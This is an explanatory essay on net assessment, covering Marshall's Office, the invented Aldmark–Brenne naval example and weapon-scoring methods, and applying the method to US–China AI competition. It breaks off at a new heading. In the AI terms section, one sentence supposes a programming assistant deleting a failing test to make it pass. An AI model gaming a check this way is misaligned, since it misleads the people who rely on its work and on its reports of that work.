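# Net assessment and long-term competition in AI

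## What net assessment is and how it began

Net assessment is a long-range comparison of competitors that looks at both sides together to diagnose where each stands and where it is heading. The United States Department of Defense adopted it in the early 1970s to track its military competition with the Soviet Union. Andrew Marshall, an economist by training, did more than anyone to shape it, and he directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment ("the Office") from 1973 to 2015. The Pentagon closed the Office in 2025 and restored it the same year. People still dispute how well the Office's long-range judgments held up, but the method can be used outside the Office and beyond the Cold War. *Net Assessment*, a practical guide for military officers (Bracken, 2006), recommends trying it on any problem that involves competition, and the contest between the United States and China over artificial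 intelligence is clearly such a problem.

The "net" in net assessment means what it does in "net profit". An assessor sets what one side can do against what the other can do, much as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue. Defence analysts call their own side Blue and the rival Red. Bracken describes a case in which nobody put the two together. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, estimated how hard Soviet nuclear bombers could hit the United States. They did not know that the bombers had bad engines and that many would have failed over the Arctic. A handful of intelligence officers knew, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling anyone. RAND's studies therefore made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect it.

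An accountant can calculate profit as a sum because it is measured in a single currency. Ships, budgets, habits of command and engine reliability have no common unit, so an assessor has to use judgment to weigh them together.

Marshall explained what he meant by net assessment in memoranda he wrote while on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2012), a biographical study of Marshall's early career, quotes a memorandum in which he gave the term two senses: a comparison of the United States with a rival in some area of national security, and the most comprehensive kind of analysis there is. He reduced the task to four questions. Is there a problem? How big is it? Is it getting better or worse? What causes it?

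Later definitions came from people close to the Office. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, quotes the two best known. Eliot Cohen, a former military assistant there, called it "the appraisal of military balances" in *Net Assessment* (1990). Stephen Rosen, a former civilian assistant, called it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war". Rosen's definition is the better guide because it covers how two sides respond to each other, in peacetime as well as war, whereas one could appraise a balance by counting tanks on a given day. In Skypek's own definition, net assessment is comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking, and it leaves the choice of policy to others.

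Sources give different dates for the memorandum in which Marshall wrote down the four questions. Schutte dates it to 26 April 1972, while Skypek dates the same wording to 10 April 1973. Schutte also cites a version from August 1972, so Marshall probably kept reissuing the same text during a long bureaucratic fight.

### Four parts and an invented rivalry

Skypek, following Cohen, divides an assessment into trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. A made-up case shows what each part adds. Two small countries, Aldmark and Brenne, face each other across a strait that both of them fish. Aldmark commissions the assessment, so it is Blue and Brenne is Red. Aldmark has 20 patrol ships and Brenne has 12, which puts Aldmark comfortably ahead on a simple count.

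Analysts identify *trends* by looking at the past. Ten years ago Aldmark had 24 ships and Brenne had 6. Since then Aldmark has lost four and Brenne has gained six. If both continue at that rate, the fleets will be level in eight years, at about 17 ships each. Someone comparing one year with the next would have noticed little change. Skypek makes the same point about defence budgets, where small annual rises seem insignificant until they are added up.

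*Doctrine* is how each side means to use what it has (Cohen's term was "concepts of operation"). Marshall's favourite illustration, which he used in a 1966 RAND paper, was that in 1940 Germany beat French and British forces at least equal to its own in numbers and equipment, which shows that equal forces do not guarantee a stalemate. Aldmark patrols all year, with about seven ships at sea at any moment and the rest in port for repairs or training. Brenne keeps its whole fleet in harbour and plans to send everything out at once in a crisis. Brenne could therefore have 12 ships in the strait against Aldmark's seven on the first morning of a surprise confrontation.

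An *asymmetry* is a lasting difference between competitors in resources, aims, habits or methods that may favour one of them. Brenne crews its ships with one-year conscripts and has no dry dock, and its ships start to break down after about three weeks at sea. Aldmark has career sailors and a large repair yard. Brenne has the advantage in a confrontation that lasts days, but Aldmark has it if the confrontation lasts months.

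Assessors use these findings to build *scenarios*. Skypek describes them projecting trends forward 20 or 25 years, picking out plausible situations, and playing some of them as wargames, with a Blue team, a Red team and a neutral Control team that referees. In one game Brenne occupies the fishing grounds just before a treaty comes up for renewal, and the two governments settle within ten days, so Aldmark's repair yard plays no part. In another the quarrel lasts all winter, and Brenne's fleet is back in harbour by the fourth week. A good Red team acts as Brenne would, given its conscripts and its fears, which is the main protection against mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks and decides as one does oneself. A game cannot show that events would go that way, since other players might have settled on day three or not at all. According to *Surviving and shaping long term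 competitions*, an essay on the method, one reason to pair games with trends is that players get a feel for the rival's options from inside, and the measured record keeps them from trusting that feel too much.

Aldmark's assessor can now answer Marshall's questions. Aldmark has a problem, but only in a short crisis, and it amounts to about five ships on the first day. The problem is getting worse because Brenne is building more ships. Brenne's shipyards are part of the cause, but Aldmark's own patrol rota contributes at least as much, because it leaves 13 of Aldmark's 20 ships in port.

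### Bracken's six features

The four parts could serve as the chapter headings of a report, while Bracken's guide describes something closer to habits of mind. He calls net assessment a practice, like running a business, and names six perspectives that a practitioner learns to take.

Bracken begins with *strategic interaction*, the idea that a defence policy should take account of how the opponent will react. He says game theory, the mathematical tool for this, has never proved very useful here. The competitors he describes are sprawling organisations that split large problems into small ones, hand them to separate departments, and often fail to put the answers back together, which is how the RAND bomber estimates went wrong.

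Net assessment also looks at *longer time spans*. Officials tend to think in terms of news cycles or presidential terms, which are too short to show slow changes. Bracken gives the example of China's missiles facing Taiwan, which increased from almost none in the mid-1980s to more than 800 when he wrote, with little change in any single year. Perceptions of power change even more slowly. In October 1941, the journalist John Gunther called Britain the strongest military power in Asia, a view he took from interviews with leaders across the region that summer, but Japan proved them all wrong within months.

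In a discussion of getting things right with a little thought, Bracken urges assessors to look for important problems that nobody is studying. In the 1970s, he heard Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, tell Pentagon officials that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the problem for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it. The story supports the claim that two days' work is better than none, but it gives no reason to think that Kahn's juniors had the right answer.

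*Socio-bureaucratic behaviour*, as Bracken calls it, is probably the most distinctive item on his list. He says that many Soviet weapons made more sense as the work of rival design bureaus than as parts of a careful plan, which American analysts used to read into every Soviet weapon. Bureaus with political influence or prestige got more than their share of the money. Similarly, Aldmark's navy may keep its wasteful rota because captains need days at sea to win promotion. If so, the cause of Aldmark's weakness is a personnel rule, and an analyst who treated Aldmark as a single rational planner would never find it.

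Bracken and Skypek both list *strategic asymmetries*, but Bracken uses the term more broadly, for any difference between competitors, regardless of who benefits. In the 1970s General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour market. Toyota and Nissan handled production and inventory quite differently, and over the next 30 years they took market share from both General Motors and Ford. This asymmetry is obvious in hindsight, but an assessor has to work out in advance which of many differences will matter.

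The last of the six is that *strategy has many parts*. Technology, organisation and people have to fit together, and direct rivalry is only one of the forces involved. Access to energy or influence over a region may matter as much. Bracken thinks national security studies too often assume that easing the rivalry would solve the whole problem.

### Threat assessment, systems analysis and the case for diagnosis

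A net assessment examines both sides of a competition, while a threat assessment reports only what a rival can do and may intend. People often confuse the two. Marshall distinguished them in a paper of May 1973, where he wrote that his assessments would include American forces, programmes and policies. In Aldmark, an intelligence officer writing a threat assessment would describe Brenne's 12 ships, its building programme and its plan to sail them all at once. The report could be entirely accurate and still omit Aldmark's own patrol rota, because intelligence officers report on foreign countries.

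Information about one's own side can be hard to get. Skypek notes that the armed services do not always want to give a civilian office unflattering accounts of their readiness. Secrecy between intelligence programmes can also be an obstacle. A declassified CIA memorandum reproduces a complaint by the then defence secretary that walls between programmes too often made it "very difficult to obtain net assessments" of America's relative position, particularly on technical matters.

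Systems analysis is another related method, and Robert McNamara relied on it heavily as defence secretary for most of the 1960s. An analyst takes a defined objective, a budget and a set of options, and works out which option does best. Aldmark's navy might ask for the cheapest mix of ships and aircraft that would keep watch over the strait. That question is useful and can be answered if everyone agrees on the objective and Brenne's behaviour doesn't change. Bracken says most of the problems that net assessors take up lack this structure at the start, so the assessors prefer simple numbers and long argument to elaborate models.

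In an August 1973 letter that Schutte quotes, Marshall himself complained about how these studies portrayed the opponent. Analysts had developed the methods in the 1950s for "a rich man countering the activities of a poor man", and the poor man was largely fictional. Where they knew nothing about him, they assumed that he had no problems, or that he would use his weapons as well as possible. Marshall wanted the most accurate picture available of the real opponent, including his problems. In the same letter, he conceded that net assessment was "not that distinctive in terms of methodologies". It differed in the questions analysts chose and in their refusal to idealise the opponent.

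Marshall also wrote that assessors should diagnose problems and opportunities without recommending actions, and he called this point especially significant. He gave few reasons for it. According to Skypek, he thought that broad questions about where the country stood were getting lost in the bureaucracy and that someone close to the president had to ask them. Bracken explains it as a division of labour in which policymakers choose the strategy. Skypek also borrows a comparison from Machiavelli, that a doctor who catches a disease early has more treatments to choose from.

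There was probably also a political reason. Marshall worried in 1973 that net assessment would get caught up in quarrels over "bureaucratic prerogatives", and an office that told the navy which ships to buy would have antagonized the navy. Modesty may have been another reason, since he expected the first assessments to be "crude, tentative, and controversial". In the strait example, the assessor reports that the rota causes much of the weakness but doesn't recommend a response. The minister decides whether to change the rota, build ships, renegotiate the treaty or accept the risk.

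Marshall did not always keep to this himself. In his August 1973 letter, he also urged the Pentagon to find areas of comparative advantage and "try to move the competition into these areas", which is strategic advice.

### From Eisenhower to the Pentagon

The American government had tried something similar before. In January 1953 the National Security Council set up a small group to estimate each year what a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would do to both countries. In 1955 the group became permanent as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, led by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. It looked about two years ahead and considered only nuclear war. After a report in January 1956, President Eisenhower wrote in his diary that such a war would bring total economic collapse and leave about 65 per cent of the population needing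 medical care, most of which would be unavailable. McNamara had the subcommittee abolished in the mid-1960s, arguing that other offices already did its work.

Marshall was then at RAND, which he had joined in 1949. In his 1966 paper, he argued that one can estimate a country's military power only relative to that of another country or alliance. He was also reading and talking to people well outside military circles. In the mid-1960s, he and James Schlesinger, a RAND colleague, made trips to Harvard Business School to trade ideas with experts on management (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). Such influences helped Schlesinger see why the Soviet Union kept spending heavily on air defences that were becoming obsolete. In 1970, when Marshall was a consultant to the National Security Council, the two men compared American and Soviet forces for a small panel there. Marshall found that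 nobody had good data on such matters as Soviet logistics and readiness, or a proper method for working out how the two forces would fare against each other.

President Nixon created a formal net assessment body on 5 November 1971 as part of a reorganisation of American intelligence. The White House's directive, *Organization and Management of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Community* (1971), spends several pages on budgets and committees before a single paragraph near the end establishes a Net Assessment Group within the National Security Council staff. Marshall had drafted the directive, but Schutte reports that someone else added that paragraph without telling him. The National Security Council's *Minutes of Meeting* record that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, announced early in December that Marshall would run the group.

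The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, saw a grab for power by Kissinger. On 6 December 1971 he created a rival post inside the Pentagon, Director of Net Assessment, but left it empty, and very little happened for more than a year. In March 1973, after Laird had gone, Marshall sent Kissinger five options. One was to give up, and another was to have several departments jointly define net assessment. Marshall warned that such a group was unlikely to produce much of value and that Kissinger should see it as "a ploy to get the major players materially involved". He recommended a small joint study with the Pentagon instead, but Kissinger chose the group. Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), dated 29 March, ordered a paper defining the process, its topics and its methods, and Marshall was to chair the work. Marshall was also trying to get several suspicious departments to sign,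 so the definitions of that spring should not be read as pure theory.

Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the only senior official to dissent. He objected that the concept was still ill-defined and that civilians should not assess military matters, which belonged to the Joint Chiefs. The first complaint was fair, and Marshall had said much the same about the state of the methods. Cohen later gave a practical answer to the second, which was that officers change posts every two or three years and this work needs people who stay. In June, Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* passed on Nixon's approval of the programme.

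Schlesinger became defence secretary that summer and persuaded Marshall to move to the Pentagon. On 18 October 1973 Marshall took up the post that Laird had created but never filled, and in November the power to commission assessments passed to the defence secretary. Some writers date the Office to Laird's directive in 1971, and others to Marshall's arrival in 1973. The later date is more useful because the post was empty until then.

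### Some terms from AI

The AI systems that matter here learn from data. During training, computers adjust a vast set of numbers inside the model, called parameters or "weights", until the model does well at tasks such as predicting text or solving problems. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a system can drop out of the category without changing.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run these systems. In practice it means specialised chips in large data centres and the electricity to power them. It is AI's closest equivalent to the ship count in the strait, because it is physical, partly countable and easy to mistake for the whole balance.

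An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone, including a rival, can download and run. Its developer cannot take it back after releasing it.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary widely, so two people who disagree about when it will arrive may only be using different definitions.

*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. For instance, a programming assistant told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. The same kind of fault could do far more harm in a system that can act on its own for days or that runs something important. A country can build a misaligned system whether it is ahead, behind, or not competing with anyone.

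## Deciding which AI competition to assess

Before comparing two sides, an assessor has to decide who is competing, for what, and over how many years. People who talk about an AI "race" often have different contests in mind. Two assessors could agree on all the facts and still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the contest is about inventing the most capable system and the other thinks it is about using AI. The first would count chips and compare models, while the second would visit factories and hospitals to see how they use AI.

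### How Marshall framed the Soviet competition

Marshall gave his own answers in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* (1972), a RAND report for the US Air Force. The competitors were the United States and the Soviet Union. Like Bracken later, he wanted intelligence estimates to account for the bureaucratic rivalries that shaped Soviet forces. He also doubted the popular picture of an arms race in which each side responds promptly to the other's moves. He wrote that almost all the better studies in the classified literature showed a slower and more complicated process.

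He listed several likely American goals in the competition, including deterring attacks on the United States and its allies, reducing the chance of accidental war, limiting the spread of nuclear material, and competing efficiently while making it harder for the Soviets to keep up. He expected these goals to conflict, and he argued against people who judged every weapons programme only by its effect on stability. Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, a review for the Pentagon, argues that before buying a weapon, officials should therefore ask what strategy suits that part of the competition. To answer, they need a view of how they want its pace, scope and stability to develop.

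Marshall called the competition with the Soviet Union "for planning purposes, endless", a phrase quoted in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile National Interest article on his record. The long horizon changed the analysis because both sides had limited money. The United States could not keep buying expensive insurance against every unlikely Soviet move. It also could not keep leading in every technology it thought important, so Marshall asked in which fields it could most profitably let the Soviets lead.

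The weak point is his claim that the rivalry was practically unavoidable. He told assessors to check whether this was true, but he also recommended preparing a case for it to persuade a wider public, which was odd to do before anyone had checked. The Soviet Union dissolved less than 20 years later. This doesn't refute him, because he was making a planning assumption rather than a forecast, but officials who assume an endless rivalry may help to prolong one. Someone framing the AI competition should check whether it is unavoidable, but should not prepare a case to persuade the public that it is.

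### A sprint, a marathon or several races

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from a Washington think tank, plainly presents the competition as a sprint. The competitors are two national "ecosystems" of companies, researchers and government programmes. The prize is AGI, which the think tank sees as the next technology to reshape economies, after electrification and digitisation. The memo urges several parallel "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, and says that decisive action now can secure American dominance "for the next century".

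*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) explains that sprinters believe the first country to reach AGI will enjoy productivity gains that lead to further gains, and that its rivals will therefore probably never catch up. But the memo also describes AGI as arriving in levels, so the contest has no obvious finish line.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, rejects the idea that AI competition has a finish line but still considers it urgent. Its *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon, and that the chance may not last. Anthropic ranks model capability above domestic adoption, distribution abroad and political resilience, because it expects the best models to drive much of the other three. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict,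 which is a good reason to check its evidence.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong AI competition. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he instead proposes an "AI diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy, government or military. He bases his argument on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, which suggests that leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on spreading them widely, according to the summary of his book in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

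People who accept this framing agree on what to measure but still disagree about who is ahead. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China looks far from being a scientific superpower when judged by diffusion. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China may be years ahead in deployment, while CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* questions whether China has any diffusion advantage.

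In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, describes an AI competition that is splitting into several: building the most advanced models, controlling computing infrastructure, deciding whose technology and standards the world uses, and putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different parts.

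The United States and China may have different goals for AI. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and services and are not aiming for AGI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre identify five races, including a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further by subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse from each country's gains.

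### What evidence would favour each account

The sprint account depends on leads that grow, and fast progress alone doesn't ensure this because both sides could speed up together. An assessor can measure the *capability lag*, the time one side needs to reach a level of AI performance that the other has already reached. If the lag lengthened while the follower was investing heavily, that would strongly support the sprint account, especially if the leader's own AI was doing research that the follower could not copy. Anthropic points out that developers increasingly use AI to build new models, so part of that mechanism already exists. Chan puts the Chinese lag at several months or more, which is hardly an insurmountable lead. But if progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability, so an assessor has to track both the lag and the gap.

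Ding's account would be stronger if countries with access to similar models got very different results from them, and if those differences matched how widely people used AI. Kahl's would be stronger if different countries led in different areas for years. If the country with the best models also led in foreign markets and in factories, the races he treats as separate would effectively be one.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a simulation study, complicates the choice. It models two competing economies and follows the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. In the model, better technology leads to wider deployment, which teaches developers how to improve the technology and brings in profits that pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment closed the gap, and in others this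 feedback passed a threshold and a modest lead grew into dominance.

In the simulations, learning from deployment and reinvesting the profits could be enough for dominance, even without AI that improves itself. The sprinters could therefore be right that a country can gain a permanent lead but wrong about how, since Ding's marathon might produce one. Sytsma recommends watching how fast deployment grows, how heavily each side invests in hardware, and how much a model improves through use. The simulations show what could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. They also assume that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it.

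### When the prize changes during the contest

The Office held a summer study on AI in 2016. Daniels and Chang (2021) acknowledge that *National Power After AI*, their paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, "benefitted directly" from that study, though they don't specify which ideas they took. Marshall's influence is still easy to see. Daniels and Chang reject any universal measure of power and borrow his example of Japan, which in 1938 had about half of America's population and a tenth of its output, yet built a navy that could challenge it. They advise analysing each competition on its own terms, and they look 20 to 30 years ahead.

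They mainly object to the picture of a broad race in which whoever uses AI most and soonest wins. In their view, a major innovation also changes what power consists of. It can add new elements, as railways did with access to steel. For AI, they suggest compute and organisations that can handle data safely. It can also change how much existing elements matter. Population may matter less once machines do more mental work, while productive scientists may matter more.

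An innovation can even change states' goals. Before the Industrial Revolution, conquering land was a main way for a state to grow rich, but afterwards it could do so by raising productivity. Daniels and Chang worry that AI will make authoritarian control easier and large-scale manipulation of foreign opinion more tempting. They describe their thinking as preliminary, and the forecasts about goals are the most speculative part. Still, an assessor's account of what states are competing for can go out of date within the period the assessment covers.

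*Surviving and shaping long term competitions* draws a different lesson from the method, that analysts should ask whether the parties can avoid, limit or reshape a competition before anyone plans to win it. Marshall's 1972 framing left little room for that question. The essay also treats companies as possible competitors and suggests studying the incentives inside AI laboratories, how they make decisions and what they believe their advantages are.

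### Companies build the technology

The competitors Marshall assessed owned their weapons, whereas frontier AI belongs mostly to private firms. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the American government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal calls the leading laboratories geopolitical actors in their own right and says they understand their systems better than regulators do.

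This makes it hard to say who Blue is. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as the American military was using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. An assessor who simply counted Anthropic's models as American capabilities would miss this dispute. Segal reports that the interests of firms and the state also diverge at times in China, but the Communist Party is clearly in command.

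The American companies also compete with each other. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) blames American technologists and policymakers for a misleading story about a race between two countries. If American firms are mainly racing each other, their haste is poor evidence about China, and it might continue even if China stopped competing.

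Some of the same people helped to shape the story of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's thinking partly to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, and lists the Special Competitive Studies Project, RAND and the Georgetown centre among the influences. That history is a reason for some caution, but it doesn't settle which account is right. RAND also published Ding's case against the sprint, and the Georgetown centre published Daniels and Chang's case against it.

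The best remedy is probably to look inside each side, as Marshall did with the Soviet Union. For AI, the assessor would keep the two countries as the main competitors, list the leading firms separately under each, and record what each government can actually obtain from them.

### A 20-year method and a technology that changes in months

*Marshall at the Revolution*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that after the Cold War Marshall complained that the Pentagon was neglecting major competitors who might emerge 20 to 30 years later. The AI debate covers much shorter periods. Anthropic looked about two years ahead, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses a thought experiment set in 2035. For some of the things people most want to know, there is barely any long-term trend to study. Webster notes that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI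 system, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That trend covers only about two years, so analysts could not sensibly extend it over two decades.

Experts also disagree about how soon a new capability starts to matter. Anthropic expects a government to field one in "weeks, not years", while The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that armed forces need years to absorb AI. Both could be right about different uses. A hacking unit can start using a better model almost at once, but an army that wants to fight differently has to buy equipment, retrain people and rewrite its doctrine. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that diffusion through the economy takes decades, citing electricity, computing and the internet. AI may spread faster than they did, because it can write much of the software needed to install it.

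The method is therefore most useful for features that change slowly, such as chipmaking. Anthropic attributes the American and allied lead to decades of research across several countries, and notes that China began investing heavily years before the export controls. Electricity supply, population and the number of trained scientists also change slowly, as do the habits of organisations. Daniels and Chang recall that the US Air Force wanted to concentrate on crewed bombers and adopted intercontinental missiles only under direct pressure from President Eisenhower. Relations between a government and its technology firms probably change slowly too, at least in China. Model rankings, prices and export rules change faster, so an assessor should expect to revise any findings about them.

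This list assumes that some features of the competition change slowly, and AI itself could make that assumption false. If advanced models speed up chipmaking research, as Anthropic expects, a lead built over decades might grow or vanish in a few years. An assessor should write down which features they are treating as slow to change and check them every few months.

Another option is to replace dates with phases. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. This avoids guessing a year, although CNAS concedes that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it.

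### One question put in three ways

Suppose an official asks whether America's position in AI is getting better or worse relative to China's. An assessor could turn that into any of the following questions (the dates are illustrative).

| Framing | Question | Horizon | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | Who will reach AGI first, and could the other catch up? | 2030 | Capability lag, compute, AI's share of AI research |
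| Diffusion | Whose economy and armed forces will gain more from AI? | 2045 | Adoption, productivity, supply of trained workers |
| Separate races | Where will each side lead, and will a lead in one area help in others? | 2035 | Position in each area and the links between areas |

The same event can lead to very different conclusions depending on which competition is being assessed. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the second most powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. In the sprint assessment this is clearly bad news, because China gets more of the input it most lacks when a few months might decide the outcome. The assessor would want to know how many chips arrive and whether China's capability lag shrinks.

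In the diffusion assessment, the chip sale could have a small effect. If Chinese hospitals and factories are short of computing power, the chips will speed up their adoption of AI, but if they are short of skilled staff or usable data, extra chips will do little. The assessor would have to find out which shortage they face, and might spend more time studying training colleges than the sale.

Assessing the races separately gives a split result. Kahl thinks American firms could keep their lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms gain ground in selling cheaper technology abroad and in applying AI to machines and infrastructure. The administration hoped the sales would earn revenue and keep customers on American standards, so an assessor would have to examine those effects too.

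Treating AI competition as separate races is the safest way to start, because an assessor can still conclude later that another framing is correct. If a lead in frontier models soon brings a lead everywhere else, the people who call it a sprint were right, and if adoption decides most of the results, Ding was. But almost any evidence fits a verdict of "mixed", so an assessor who uses this framing should say beforehand what would count against it, such as one country leading in all of Kahl's areas by 2030.

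## Choosing measures: lessons from the US-Soviet comparison

Once assessors know which competition they are studying, they need to choose what to measure. The easiest measure is usually a count of what each side owns, such as tanks, warships or AI chips. American analysts spent much of the Cold War trying to judge from counts like these who would win, and mostly failed.

### What a count leaves out

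Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, called the usual tables of men, divisions and weapons an evasion of the problem, because nobody can tell from them whether one country's forces could deal with another's, which depends heavily on distance and supply. He preferred maps of Asia on which analysts had drawn lines showing how far away the United States and China could each support a given number of units. The two countries' lines met well inside the continent, even in places as difficult as India's northern border.

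Marshall also doubted that countries can be ranked by power. Country A might beat B, and B might beat C, while C beats A. If that can happen, a single score per country can't represent their relative power, because scores always put countries in order.

In his example of Germany's victory in France in 1940, Skypek notes that the Allies had the larger force overall, but that the Germans outnumbered them in the sector where the main breakthrough came. German doctrine concentrated forces in a way that a count of the whole front would not reveal. Skypek adds that countries with larger forces have still won most of their wars against countries with smaller ones, so force size is somewhat informative.

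*Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) reports Robert McQuie's analysis of 571 battles, most of them fought between 1600 and 1973. When attackers had at least 4.6 times the defenders' numbers, the defence succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. It succeeded 36 per cent of the time at about 3.5 or 4 to 1, and 45 per cent when the attackers were the smaller force. Watts concludes that force ratios very rarely drive outcomes. That is a little strong, since commanders choose when to attack, and those who attack a larger force probably have some other advantage. But an assessor who knew only the ratio would have guessed wrong in many of these battles.

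### Scoring the weapons

An obvious way to improve a count is to give better weapons more weight. In 1972 the US Army told its Concepts Analysis Agency to work out a method, which became known as WEI/WUV (Weapon Effectiveness Indices/Weighted Unit Values). The agency sorted ground weapons into nine categories, from tanks to small arms, and picked a reference weapon in each, such as the M16 rifle. The reference weapon scored 1, and analysts rated everything else in the category against it. For armoured personnel carriers, which carry infantry, they used this formula:

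score = 0.3F + 0.3M + 0.15S + 0.25T

F stands for firepower, M for mobility, S for survivability and T for the number of troops carried. Most had their own formulas, and in the first version mobility alone was a sum of 11 terms. Where nobody could measure a characteristic, panels of military experts estimated it using the Delphi technique, in which people revise their answers over several rounds until they roughly agree.

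To score a whole division, analysts multiplied the number of each weapon by its score and added up the results within each category. They then multiplied each category's total by a weight, which expert panels had also chosen, and which could differ between attack and defence. The sum of the nine results was the division's value. These are five of the nine categories for an illustrative American division:

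| Category | Weapons | Number × score | Category weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 699 | 350 | 73 | 25,573 |
| Personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Small arms | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,089 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,468 |

The division's total was 122,696. Its personnel carriers contributed more to that total than all its artillery, which may or may not be reasonable. The result depends on how much the panels thought a carrier and a howitzer were worth.

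A smaller example shows how much the weights matter. Blue has 1,000 tanks and 600 guns, while Red has 1,500 tanks and 400 guns.

| Weights | Blue | Red | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1, gun 1 | 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 | 1,500 + 400 = 1,900 | Red |
| Tank 0.5, gun 2 | 500 + 1,200 = 1,700 | 750 + 800 = 1,550 | Blue |
| Tank 4, gun 1 | 4,000 + 600 = 4,600 | 6,000 + 400 = 6,400 | Red |

Red has 500 more tanks and Blue has 200 more guns, so Blue leads only if a gun is worth more than two and a half tanks. The weights in the last row come from a Moscow news conference in March 1989, where Viktor Tatarnikov said a tank was worth four or five artillery pieces.

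Adding up scores also assumes that quality and quantity trade off evenly, so that 500 weapons rated 2 equal 1,000 weapons rated 1. Frederick Lanchester had proposed a different relationship in 1914. In his model, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective they are:

dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB

Blue has B shooters, each with effectiveness β, and Red has R shooters, each with effectiveness ρ. The two sides are evenly matched when βB² = ρR². To match 1,000 opponents, 500 shooters must therefore each be four times as effective. Numbers are squared because the larger force has more people firing and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

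Lanchester's model doesn't describe most real battles well either. McQuie studied 80 defeats from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Half of the failed attacks ended before the attackers had lost 4 per cent of their force, and half of the failed defences before the defenders had lost 8 per cent. He attributed about 64 per cent of the defeats to enemy manoeuvre, such as encirclement, and only 12 per cent to enemy firepower.

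The Office's 1978 assessment of the European balance used Army scores that rated the ground forces of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in Central Europe at 1.5 times NATO's in 1965 and 1.85 times in 1977. The trend is more believable than either ratio, because giving a weapon the wrong weight distorts both years in much the same way, at least while the mix of weapons stays similar. But the scores omitted combat aircraft, and by the late 1970s both sides believed that NATO had a substantial advantage in the air.

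Later systems filled some of the gaps. TASCFORM (Technique for Assessing Force Modernization), developed by the Analytic Sciences Corporation, started with aircraft. It was still a static score, meaning analysts rated the equipment without simulating a battle. In 1986 the Office and the CIA began applying several scoring systems to the same NATO and Warsaw Pact forces to see whether they could agree on which were valid. Before they had finished, Marshall wrote that such measures were useful for long-term trends but "clearly fail as predictors of outcomes". In 1992 Ed Vandiver, who ran the agency that had invented WEI/WUV, said that nobody knew what any of the current American scores meant, because nobody had defined them precisely.

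### The quarrel over Central Europe

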